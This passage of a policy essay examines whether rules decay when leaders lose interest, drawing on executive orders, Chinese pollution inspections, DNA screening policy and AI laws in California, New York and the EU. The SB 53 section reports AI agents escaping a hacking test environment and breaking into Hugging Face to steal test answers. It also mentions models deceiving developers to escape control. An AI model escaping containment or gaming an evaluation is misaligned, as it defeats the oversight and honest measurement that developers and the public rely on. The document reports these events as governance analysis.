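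CAISI may have suffered the most. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, said the hope was for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make such policy. Others think that closeness to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, as the bottleneck argument would predict.

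No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a finding. But the centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. NIST published guidance on evaluation methods in November, but it doesn't include results for particular models, so outsiders could not detect a softened result if there were one. An informal reporting line makes detection harder because it leaves fewer documents than a formal transfer would. Moving three senior people out of a small centre could also slow its testing, even if it speeds up the decisions that depend on the tests.

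### Why the contrast cannot prove cause

The provisions that got leaders' attention in 2026 moved faster than those that did not, but leaders did not choose them at random. Alarm over Mythos led the White House to take up cybersecurity and gave banks, agencies and AI companies their own reasons to act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed Order 14409. A champion's job is easy when partners already agree, so the clearinghouse and the framework might have appeared nearly as quickly if Bessent had delegated them and given them no further attention.

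The instruments also differ. Officials announced a voluntary framework 62 days after the signing of Order 14409, whereas the bureau needed more than ten months to propose a reporting rule. A voluntary framework requires no comment period, and officials published no text for this one. The Biden administration could have had reports sooner if it had asked for voluntary ones, and Trump's officials would have needed a statute or a long rule-making to make testing compulsory. Some of the difference in speed that looks like the effect of attention must therefore come from the weaker instrument. Choosing a weaker instrument can also save a leader's time, since companies have less reason to fight a request they can decline.

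A leader's disagreement with a rule can also be mistaken for neglect. The new president cancelled the order behind the reporting rule on his first day, so he had not overlooked it. Grouping the rule with neglected provisions would make neglect look more harmful than it is.

The tasks inside Order 14409 offer a better comparison because they share a president, a signing date and, mostly, a deadline. If the hiring route and OMB's search for grant money finished on time without any senior official asking about them, the clearinghouse's quick launch would be little evidence that Bessent's attention mattered. If both stalled, the bottleneck argument would be stronger, provided that the responsible offices had enough staff. The comparison can't be made yet because the tasks with known outcomes are the ones the White House cared about and announced. GAO could determine most of the six unknown outcomes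 by interviewing officials, as it did for 13 requirements of Order 14110, though the classified work would be harder to assess.

The accord will soon provide a little more evidence. If all six companies have hired auditors by 31 December, Clayton's meeting may be the reason, or they may have been planning to do so since September. An auditor's first completed report would be stronger evidence, because no company has promised one by any date and somebody will probably have to ask for it.

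## Whether rules fade when leaders move on

Hiring an auditor by December is easier than acting on an auditor's findings three years later, perhaps under a president who had no part in the accord. Officials can carry out a rule well at first and then let it decay, meaning that it weakens in practice whether or not anyone changes the text. According to the bottleneck argument, rules will decay once leaders stop asking about them. Some rules do fade this way, but many outlast their sponsors, and at least one AI-related rule came back in a stricter form under the president who had cancelled the order behind it.

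### Five forms of decay

A rule can decay in at least five ways, and each leaves different evidence.

| Form | What happens | How to detect it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal | Someone with the power to cancel the rule does so | Read official journals such as the Federal Register | Trump rescinded Order 14110 in January 2025 |
| Missed renewal | A time-limited rule expires, or an update that it needs does not arrive | Compare the dates in the text with what officials have published | The law requiring AI inventories runs out in 2028 unless Congress extends it |
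| Falling enforcement | The rule stands, but officials inspect less or stop penalising breaches | Count inspections and penalties each year against the number of bodies covered | Punjab's clinic inspections rose when the app arrived and had fallen back within a year |
| Paper compliance | The documents keep coming, but the conduct behind them has stopped | Make unannounced visits or tests and compare them with the documents | An agency renews its AI compliance plan every two years but no longer tests its systems |
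| Policy drift | The text and the enforcement stay the same while the world changes, so the rule achieves less | Test whether the rule still catches the cases its drafters had in mind | A reporting threshold misses new models that are just as capable but need less computing |

If inspectors find fewer breaches, they may be inspecting less, or the sites may be better run. Counting visits helps to tell these apart, but it does not show whether the visits have become superficial.

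The political scientist Jacob Hacker described drift in American social policy in 2004. He argued that social programmes came to protect families less as families' risks changed, although few politicians had voted to cut the programmes. The federal minimum wage is a simple example. Congress raised it to $7.25 an hour in 2009 and left it there for more than 15 years, while rising prices reduced what it could buy. Hacker stressed that drift can be deliberate, since opponents who lack the votes to repeal a law may still be able to block its updates, which looks much like neglect from outside.

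Drift is a particular danger for AI rules because drafters often have to set a technical threshold, as the Commerce Department did in its proposed reporting rule. If developers learn to build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, the rule won't cover it, even if officials enforce it perfectly.

### How long orders stay on the books

Most executive orders, unlike Order 14110, are not revoked by the next president. Presidents signed nearly 6,500 executive orders between 1937 and January 2021, and about 74 per cent had not been formally revoked by the end of that period. A typical non-ceremonial order had about an 11 per cent chance of being revoked in the next presidential term. The chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party.

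Thrower (2017) argues in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* that how long an executive order lasts depends partly on fixed features of the order and partly on later political changes. In data from 1937 to 2013, Thrower found that orders were more likely to be revoked when the sitting president disagreed with the policy. But a single order that President Ronald Reagan signed in 1986 accounts for about 23 per cent of the revocations in the data, and the main results are weaker without it.

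Reagan's order cancelled more than 360 old orders, which the White House described as obsolete or inactive. Many had presumably stopped mattering years earlier. The fact that a rule has not been cancelled is therefore weak evidence that officials still follow it, and the 74 per cent figure must include many orders that no longer matter.

Congress ends programmes for similar reasons. In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) followed federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003 and found that a programme was more likely to shrink or end when the party make-up of Congress had moved away from that of the Congress that created it. This concerns disagreement more than neglect, since a Congress that ends a programme has considered it, at least briefly. The study therefore cannot show what happens to programmes that new leaders forget.

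Some orders last because there is little left to undo. In 2015 Obama recalled certain military equipment that the federal government had given to local police, including tracked armoured vehicles and grenade launchers. Police forces returned it within six months, and the Defense Department scrapped most of it. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but this had no practical effect on what the police received. Presidents have revoked 21 per cent of orders that directly move, release or set aside government property or staff, compared with 30 per cent of other orders.

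The more durable kind of order made up most executive orders until the early 1950s, but has made up only about one in five since Reagan's time. Most AI orders are of the less durable kind, because they ask agencies to keep doing something, such as testing a system or updating a list. If a president loses interest, a recall that is already complete is unaffected, but testing can stop.

A rule can also stall while its sponsor is still in office. On his second day in office, in January 2009, Obama ordered the Guantánamo Bay prison closed within a year. Congress then restricted transfers of prisoners. In early 2013 the State Department moved the envoy responsible for closing the prison to another job and left the post empty for some months. A prisoners' hunger strike put the prison back in the news, and Obama appointed a new envoy that summer. The number of prisoners fell from about 240 to 41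 by the time he left office, but the prison stayed open. Renewed attention helped, but Obama still needed the consent of Congress to close the prison.

### After the inspectors leave

Records of repeal show what happened to a rule's text, but researchers have to measure conduct before, during and after a period of scrutiny to learn how it changed. China's campaign against air pollution gave them a chance to do this.

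In 2016 and 2017 China's central government sent inspection teams to different parts of the country in turn, for about a month each. Karplus and Wu (2020), in *Crackdowns in Hierarchies*, measured sulphur dioxide pollution around coal power plants. Concentrations at plants in the targeted cities fell by an average of 25 to 27 per cent during the inspections but rose again afterwards, and Karplus and Wu conclude that the campaign brought no lasting improvement.

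This is close to what the bottleneck argument predicts, because the pollution rules stayed the same and only the scrutiny changed. The argument explains less well why pollution returned sooner at state-owned plants that answered to the central government than at plants that answered to the city. If officials respond mainly to their superiors, the plants closest to the government that sent the inspectors should have kept pollution down longest. City officials may have kept watching their own plants after the inspectors left, while having little power over plants that answered to Beijing.

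Leaders can gain from a campaign that does not last. In an earlier version of the study, Karplus and Wu (2019) suggested that the inspections might make the state look effective and so strengthen its leaders' legitimacy, at least until citizens noticed that the pollution had come back. Lowande gives a similar account of American presidents who sign orders to get credit.

Other researchers disagree about whether the same inspections reduced sulphur dioxide. Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?*, found that the first round reduced pollution in cities in the inspected provinces and that the gains persisted, mainly for sulphur dioxide and PM10, the coarser airborne particles. *Does the “Miracle Drug” of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?* reports that particles and carbon monoxide fell but sulphur dioxide did not fall significantly.

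The three studies therefore differ on sulphur dioxide. In one it fell and came back, in another it fell and stayed down, and in the third it did not clearly fall. This may be partly because they measured different things. City air contains pollution from many sources, and China's sulphur dioxide levels were already declining in those years, so a lasting effect of the inspections is hard to separate from the national trend. Karplus and Wu looked at plants that inspectors could hold responsible, so their result deserves more weight as evidence of how people behave under scrutiny. But it comes from one campaign that lasted a month in each place, and plants may have responded partly by burning less coal for a few weeks, which they could not have kept up.

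A longer and more intensive effort had more lasting effects. Between 2008 and 2010, researchers ran a randomised experiment in 28 plants belonging to 17 Indian firms that wove cotton fabric (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018, *Do Management Interventions Last?*). Consultants diagnosed problems in every plant, then spent months helping a randomly chosen group of them adopt better management practices. Nine years after the experiment, those plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but they were still far ahead of the comparison plants. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firms, though few had spread from one firm to another.

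Bloom and colleagues report that two of the most common reasons for dropping practices were the departure of managers and directors' lack of time. Losing a manager is much like losing a champion, and a director's lack of time is the same bottleneck on a smaller scale. But the firms gave these explanations afterwards, and a director may find it more comfortable to blame a lack of time than to admit that a practice was not worth keeping. If some practices did not suit the plant, dropping them was good management.

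How a change is introduced may also affect whether it lasts. A summary of the experiment by the Innovation Growth Lab suggests that small improvements prompted by a diagnosis may be less stable than large ones introduced with intensive support. In government, a memo and a template are closer to the diagnosis, while a team that works inside an agency for months is closer to the intensive support.

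All these factories were privately owned, and their owners could see whether a practice saved money. An agency that stops testing its AI systems may notice no difference for years, so agencies have less incentive to keep testing.

### Working with half-lives

A half-life is the time in which half of something disappears. If a rule loses the same fraction of its force in every equal period, the share S that remains after time t is

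S = (1/2)^(t/h)

where h is the half-life in the same units as t. With a half-life of eight years, the share left after a four-year presidential term is (1/2)^(4/8), or about 71 per cent. With a half-life of three months, the share left after one year is (1/2)^(12/3), which is one-sixteenth, or about 6 per cent.

| Half-life | Left after 1 year | Left after 4 years | Left after 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
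| 3 months | 6 per cent | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| 1 year | 50 per cent | 6 per cent | 0.4 per cent |
| 8 years | 92 per cent | 71 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 24 years | 97 per cent | 89 per cent | 79 per cent |

Half of the practices the Indian plants had adopted were gone when the researchers came back, which fits a half-life of about nine years. The power plants in Karplus and Wu's study probably belong near the top of the table. The bottom row comes from the text of executive orders. If 11 per cent of the remaining orders go in each four-year term, half would be gone after about 24 years.

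How a leader should spend time depends on how quickly a rule fades. If a rule has an eight-year half-life, a president can settle the difficult questions in the first year and still hand most of the result to a successor. If the half-life is three months, officials have to renew their effort several times a year, and a year of distraction undoes nearly all of their work.

However, the constant rate is an assumption, and it fits executive orders badly. With a 24-year half-life, about 18 per cent of the orders signed in 1961 would have survived until 2021, and a large share of the 6,500 orders are older than that. Yet 74 per cent of the whole set had survived. Orders seem to be most at risk in their early years, and those that survive the first few changes of president tend to be left alone, because people have come to rely on them or because nobody remembers them.

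A mixture of strong and weak rules produces the same pattern. Suppose half of an order's provisions have a half-life of three months and the rest have a half-life of eight years. After a year about 49 per cent of the total effect remains, which looks like a half-life of one year. An analyst extrapolating from that early measurement would expect about 6 per cent to remain after four years, but the true figure would be 35 per cent, nearly all of it from the durable provisions.

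Repeal is also abrupt rather than gradual. For decades, American presidents have alternately imposed and dropped a rule that denies foreign aid to organisations abroad that provide abortions. Reagan introduced it, Bill Clinton dropped it, George W. Bush restored it, Obama dropped it, Trump expanded it and Biden dropped it. The rule did not fade during a presidency, but it vanished or returned within days of an inauguration.

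Two measurements are not enough to distinguish these patterns. The Indian plants could have dropped most of the practices in the first year after the consultants left, or lost them one at a time as managers resigned. To estimate how quickly AI rules fade, researchers would have to check the same provision several times, ideally before and after its sponsor leaves.

### Panic and neglect

A half-life formula also allows only for decline, but attention can return. Public health experts describe a cycle of panic and neglect, in which governments spend heavily on epidemic preparedness during an outbreak and lose interest afterward.

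The White House's own staffing followed this cycle. An Ebola epidemic in West Africa led Congress to approve about $5.4 billion in emergency money in December 2014, and in 2016 the Obama administration set up a White House directorate for global health security and biodefence. Trump's national security adviser merged it into another unit in May 2018, about 20 months before Covid-19 reached the United States. Officials who defended the merger said the work had continued, and no one can show that a separate directorate would have changed the course of the pandemic. Biden restored the directorate in January 2021. In December 2022 Congress created a White House pandemic office by statute, but by 2025 that office had lost almost all its staff, even though the law had not been repealed.

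The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reports that by 2026 the administration was reviving biosecurity work, years after cutting the departments responsible, because of fears that AI could make biological attacks easier.

The cycle supports the bottleneck argument in that funds and offices grew and shrank with leaders' interest. But it also shows that a later leader can revive a rule, and for a different reason than its original sponsor had. Each time, the government has to rebuild staff and working relationships that were lost in between, and in an epidemic the revival may come too late.

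### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Rules on synthetic DNA have been through most of this cycle. Scientists can order DNA by sending a genetic sequence to a company, or make it in their own laboratories with small machines called benchtop synthesisers. Screening means checking whether an order matches part of a dangerous virus, bacterium or toxin, and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. AI makes screening more important because it may help people without much training plan work with these agents.

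The American government issued voluntary guidance on nucleic acid screening in 2010, and companies turned it into industry standards that they updated in 2017. After the guidance was revised in 2023, Order 14110 led to a funding condition, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released the resulting framework on 29 April 2024. Anyone who received federal money for life sciences research would have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and synthesisers only from suppliers that screened (ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). The condition was due to apply to researchers from late April 2025.

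Trump had rescinded the parent order three months earlier, but that did not by itself cancel the framework. On 5 May 2025, days after the condition was due to start, he signed Order 14292, which gave the same office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. Nothing in the instruction suggested that he opposed screening. Rutgers' *Federal Framework for Screening the Synthesis of Nucleic Acids* quotes the order's call for a "commonsense approach" and for screening that is "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable".

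The deadline passed on 3 August 2025 without a replacement. In June 2026 Senator Jon Ossoff wrote to the science office that more than 400 days had gone by and that it was unclear whether a new framework existed (Senator Ossoff's office (2026)). He asked for written answers by 17 July. Meanwhile the health department stated on its page about the 2024 framework that agencies would revise or replace it, which gave universities no reason to spend money on complying.

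This was a missed renewal, and the cause is not public. The office may have neglected the task or lacked the staff for it. It may also have needed the time, since the eventual policy requires far more of the government than the 2024 framework did. That could explain some months of the delay, but it explains the full delay less well, especially since officials could have told universities to follow the old framework in the meantime.

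The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The new National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening is stricter than the old one in several respects.

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
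|---|---|---|
| Who confirms that screening works | Mainly the suppliers themselves | NIST, which sets standards and tests the screeners |
| Benchtop synthesisers | Covered their sale | Also requires a new machine to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions offline |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screeners also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities |

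Researchers who break the rule can lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. One researcher's breach can also count against a whole university. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the health department will also keep a public list of approved suppliers.

As of early December 2026, the government has a policy, but the requirements are not yet fully in force. Officials will phase them in over 340 days, ending in October 2027, almost two and a half years after the 2024 condition was due to start. Suppliers that already followed the industry's standards probably kept screening throughout, so some protection remained. The lapse mattered most for suppliers that did not screen, which were the reason for the rule.

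### Why this rule came back

Screening continued after its sponsor left, which is evidence against a simple claim that rules lapse when leaders leave. But Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes screening's momentum to a rare combination of bipartisan support on national security grounds, companies that wanted binding requirements, and incidents that raised concern about biosecurity. On 4 June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA, signed an open letter calling for a law on screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)).

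The companies' support makes commercial sense, because a supplier that screens bears a cost that its careless rivals avoid, and so gains if the government makes everyone screen. *Persistent Unilateral Action* uses a formal model to show how a president's action can last by strengthening a group that then defends it and softens the opposition. DNA screening fits this model only in part, because the companies had adopted their own standards years before Order 14110. The order did not create its supporters, although it may have given them something specific to ask for.

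Sentinel Bio, a non-profit group that campaigns for DNA security, thanked "champions inside and outside of government" for the new policy (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, 2026). It does not name the officials, and a campaign group has an interest in believing that campaigning works. The policy appeared five months after the open letter, which suggests that campaigning helped, but the science office may already have been close to finishing the policy.

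Few AI provisions have comparable allies, because nobody sells a product that becomes more competitive when federal grants carry AI safety conditions. Some of the rules for agencies survived the change of president in 2025, but Congress had already required some kind of guidance in those cases. DNA screening is therefore better evidence that a rule can outlive its sponsor than that most AI safety rules will do so.

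Leaders also returned to a somewhat different rule from the one that lapsed, and their attention may move on again. NIST has to write the standards, verify the screeners and test them with mock attacks, but the policy makes these duties "subject to the availability of funding". *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang Fang, 2026), a Chinese account of coverage in the journal *Science*, reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University doubted the money would arrive in time for so much work in so short a period. If NIST lacks the staff, the most likely result is compliance only on paper, with suppliers on the approved list although nobody has tested their screeners thoroughly.

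The rule is becoming outdated before it takes effect. It applies to sequences of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told *Science* that this leaves shorter pieces unchecked. Monrad and colleagues warn that new methods of assembling DNA from short pieces make gene-length screening insufficient by itself, and that AI agents may defeat many current screening methods unless developers patch them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy covers only newly made synthesisers. It encourages manufacturers to take back older machines already in laboratories but doesn't require them to.

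Monrad and colleagues tracked the new assembly methods and AI capabilities over just six months. The policy calls for a review at least every four years, so officials could meet that schedule and still leave the screening rules out of date most of the time. Keeping them current will depend on someone asking NIST for changes between reviews.

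## What keeps a rule working without a leader's attention

Legislators who expect leaders to lose interest can write rules that depend less on follow-up. They can attach a penalty that starts automatically, give outsiders a right to complain or sue, create a group that would lose money if the rule ended, or give the work to a regulator with its own staff and funds. Legislators have tried all of these in older fields such as waste, air pollution and aviation, with mixed results. Recent AI laws in California, New York and the EU use some of them.

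### Penalties that start automatically

By 1984 Congress no longer trusted the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate hazardous waste. The agency's head had resigned the year before in a scandal over its clean-up programme. The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments required EPA to decide, one group of wastes at a time, what companies could safely bury, and set deadlines of 24 to 66 months. If EPA missed a deadline, the law would in most cases ban burial of that waste. *The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984*, a legal commentary, calls these default bans "hammers".

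Some of the law's other requirements took effect on a set date without EPA regulations or any further government action. *The 1984 RCRA Amendments* calls them "self-effectuating". For example, sites that buried waste had to certify by November 1985 that they monitored groundwater and could pay for accidents. More than half did not, and they lost their permission to operate.

Companies that bury waste usually gain from regulatory delay, but the threatened ban gave them a reason to want EPA to hurry, because they would lose their landfills if it was late. EPA issued its rules for solvents and dioxins in November 1986 and for the last group of wastes in May 1990, both on time. For two groups in between, a missed deadline brought only extra conditions on burial until 1990, and EPA left many of those wastes until the end. This contrast suggests that the severity of the consequences mattered, although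 EPA may also have postponed the hardest wastes. Meeting the deadline did not guarantee sound rules, as a federal court overturned parts of the May 1990 rule in 1992.

In 1970 Congress told EPA to list hazardous air pollutants and limit them with an ample margin of safety. By 1990 EPA had set limits for seven. That year Congress named 189 pollutants itself and told EPA to base limits on what the cleanest plants in each industry achieved. If EPA ran more than 18 months late, each plant had to apply for an individual limit. EPA eventually issued 96 standards, many of them late. This penalty for delay can explain only part of that progress, because Congress had also made the task much easier by supplying the list and a simpler test.

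The 1990 law also required EPA to check, eight years after each standard, whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The law set no default penalty for late reviews. EPA missed many of the deadlines, and in dozens of cases it acted only after environmental groups sued and a court set a date.

EPA also weakened the 1990 hammer just before it was due to take effect. In 2002, with standards for many industries unfinished, the agency split the plants' applications into two parts and postponed the demanding one. Legislators can do the same. In 2011, Congress agreed to automatic spending cuts meant to force a budget deal. No deal came, and after the cuts began in 2013, Congress repeatedly relaxed them.

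A default penalty therefore has to hurt someone who can hurry the agency, but not so much that officials will cancel it. For example, a law could treat every model above a certain size as a "covered frontier model" until officials published a definition. Developers of harmless large models would then want the definition quickly.

### Complaints and lawsuits

The environmental groups could sue because the Clean Air Act lets anyone sue EPA for missing a fixed deadline. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz (1984) coined the usual term for this kind of arrangement, "fire alarm" oversight. Congress gives citizens and interest groups the information and legal standing to challenge an agency, and steps in when they complain. In "police patrol" oversight, members of Congress look for problems themselves by sampling an agency's work through hearings, reports and inspections.

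McCubbins and Schwartz argued that fire alarms suit legislators better than patrols. A patrol takes up a legislator's time with many decisions that harm nobody, while an alarm brings in a constituent who will be grateful for help. They concluded that Congress could neglect patrols and still control agencies fairly well. Their case rests mainly on legislators' incentives, and they offered little systematic data. Joel Aberbach later interviewed congressional staff and found more active monitoring than the theory suggests.

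Alarms fail in several ways. Outsiders may not notice a problem, such as a softened test result that nobody publishes. They may notice it but have no right to sue, as under Order 14409. Officials may ignore the complaints they receive. Well-organised groups also complain more than others, so an agency that responds mainly to alarms will tend to serve the interests of people who can afford lawyers.

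### People who would lose if the rule ended

Organised groups can also protect a whole rule from repeal. Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) follows American reforms after Congress passed them. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks in return for lower rates, and later Congresses put breaks back in. Taxpayers in general had benefited from the reform, but none lost enough from any single new break to fight it.

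The 1978 deregulation of airlines lasted. Congress abolished the board that had set fares and routes, which left nobody inside government to lobby for its return. Airlines then invested in new routes and hub airports, assuming the old system was gone. Patashnik concludes that a reform is likely to last if it breaks up the institutions and alliances behind the old policy and leads people to make commitments based on the new one.

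Patashnik's argument rests on a small number of cases that he already knew had succeeded or failed. Almost any reform that has lasted will have gained supporters, so their presence doesn't show that they kept it going. The argument also implies that people who have invested in a rule may oppose changes it needs.

Makers of synthetic DNA are the nearest equivalent in AI-related rules. A law requiring independent safety audits might create another such group, since audit firms would have a business to defend. But a firm that depends on fees from the companies it audits may defend the audit requirement more strongly than the quality of the audits.

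### Regulators with their own staff and money

In the United States, safety oversight of nuclear power plants continues even when the president is not paying attention to it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors permanently at each operating site and recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates. Its five commissioners serve staggered five-year terms, so a new president inherits most of them. Similarly, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an aircraft's design before airlines can carry passengers in it.

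Between February 2009 and January 2025, no accident involving a large US airliner killed more than one person. Regulators deserve only part of the credit, because aircraft also improved and airlines that crash lose customers. Inspection and certification continued during those years even though presidents and agency heads changed several times.

A permanent regulator can become too close to the industry it knows well. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In late 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio run past the date by which commission staff had wanted it inspected. Workers then found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid in one place. The commission's inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's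 costs had strongly influenced the delay.

Independence also depends on what a president will tolerate. In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, before his term ended. CAISI has much less protection than the commission because it has no independent board and no income from the companies whose models it tests.

### California's law and its first alarms

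On 29 September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Since January 2026, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have had to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report certain serious incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days. They must also send the office summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

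These duties continue whether or not the governor thinks about them, but only the state's attorney general can sue to enforce them, for up to $1 million per violation (McGuireWoods (2025)).

In February, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI answered that the safeguards applied only to models that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The Midas Project could publish its complaint but not take it to court.

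In a more serious case in July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, when AI agents escaped from the test environment. They broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models, to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A state emergency official said at an August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The legislator chairing the hearing said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

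Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* how the law could miss such an event. The law has four categories of reportable incident, and three apply only after harm has occurred, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and only if the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An official would need most of the facts about an incident to know whether the company had to report it.

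The harm requirement was a late change. A California Assembly analysis lists amendments that limited some categories to incidents that cause harm, cut the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from whistleblower protection. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the narrower protection. Its scope matters because an employee or contractor may be the only person able to raise an alarm about an unreleased model. An earlier Assembly analysis describes a draft that would have required yearly outside audits.

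Attorney General Rob Bonta pursued the Hugging Face case anyway. He announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued in November. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports his allegation that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

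The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. An unfair competition claim can rest on breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 may still play a part. But an elected official with investigators, subpoena powers and an interest in the subject kept the case going. Other attorneys general could respond without a frontier AI law, and the Iowa Attorney General (2026) was among those who wrote to OpenAI about the hack in early August.

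SB 53 still depends on a leader's attention, which Attorney General Bonta is providing. California's constitution puts the attorney general outside the governor's chain of command, so neither the governor nor the president can end the case by losing interest, though a future attorney general could.

### New York's office and Europe's dates

New York has tried to depend less on one official. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a substantial revision in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet. It imposes duties similar to California's, but it also creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already regulates banks' cybersecurity. Large developers must register with the office and pay its running costs, and the office can write regulations (Davis Wright Tremaine's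 *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). The public will be able to report incidents to it.

The EU's AI Act relies more heavily on fixed dates. Duties on developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Companies that build products on such a model can complain to the Commission, and a panel of independent scientists can send it formal alerts.

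| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay, for the most powerful models |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and the new office | European Commission |
| Top penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
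| Who can update the details | The legislature | The new office, by regulation | The Commission, for technical thresholds |

The Act's duties for high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, were also due to start on a fixed date, in August 2026. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were late, and many national authorities were not ready. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and the resulting amendment, the Digital Omnibus, moved the start date to December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

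A self-executing duty still needs preparation. If nobody makes sure that the standards are ready in time, legislators come under pressure to postpone the date. The general-purpose duties took effect on schedule, perhaps because the Commission had published a code of practice showing developers how to comply. They also affect far fewer companies, which makes preparation easier and gives fewer people a reason to lobby for delay.

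The three laws fared better than Order 14110 when leaders' priorities changed. In December 2025 Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they considered too burdensome, and Davis Wright Tremaine expects California's and New York's laws to be prime targets. Both remain law because a president cannot repeal a state law by order, so opponents need a court or Congress. The European postponement shows that a legislature can also retreat from its own statute, but it had to do so publicly and name new dates, while officials can quietly stop following a memo without doing either.

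None of this guarantees that a statute will be used. New York's office could accept a federal reporting standard in place of the state's own. The governor also chooses the head of the department that contains the office, so a governor who wanted less supervision could appoint someone who seldom asked questions.

### Rules that a successor can learn to exploit

Fixed procedures may also help a successor who wants to abuse them. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, models governments that use AI in their own decisions, such as which companies to investigate. To defend those decisions, officials write standard tests that pass or flag each proposed action. A later government that wants to harass its opponents within the letter of the law can run a proposed action through the inherited tests, reword it if it is flagged, and try again.

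In the model, a hostile government succeeds in this way with probability 1 − e^(−μ), where

μ = μ₀ + η × x × s

Here x is how much of the government's work goes through the system, and s is how standardised the tests are, from 0 to 1. The term η measures how easily insiders can turn the system's feedback into abuse, and μ₀ is the risk that would exist without the system. The government can also break the law openly, which succeeds with probability F₀. Standardisation reduces F₀ because good records make violations easier to prove. The total risk is

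F = 1 − (1 − F₀) × e^(−μ)

Peterson does not estimate these quantities from data. The table uses invented values, with F₀ = 0.5 × (1 − s)² and μ₀ = 0.

| Standardisation (s) | Risk from open abuse alone | Total risk, weak safeguards (η × x = 0.4) | Total risk, strong safeguards (η × x = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 0.25 | 28 per cent | 35 per cent | 32 per cent |
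| 0.5 | 13 per cent | 28 per cent | 21 per cent |
| 0.75 | 3 per cent | 28 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 1 | 0 | 33 per cent | 18 per cent |

Early standardisation helps a great deal because it makes blatant abuse hard. Later standardisation prevents little further open abuse but makes the tests more predictable, so total risk starts to rise. Total risk is lowest when s is about 0.63 with weak safeguards and about 0.8 with strong ones.

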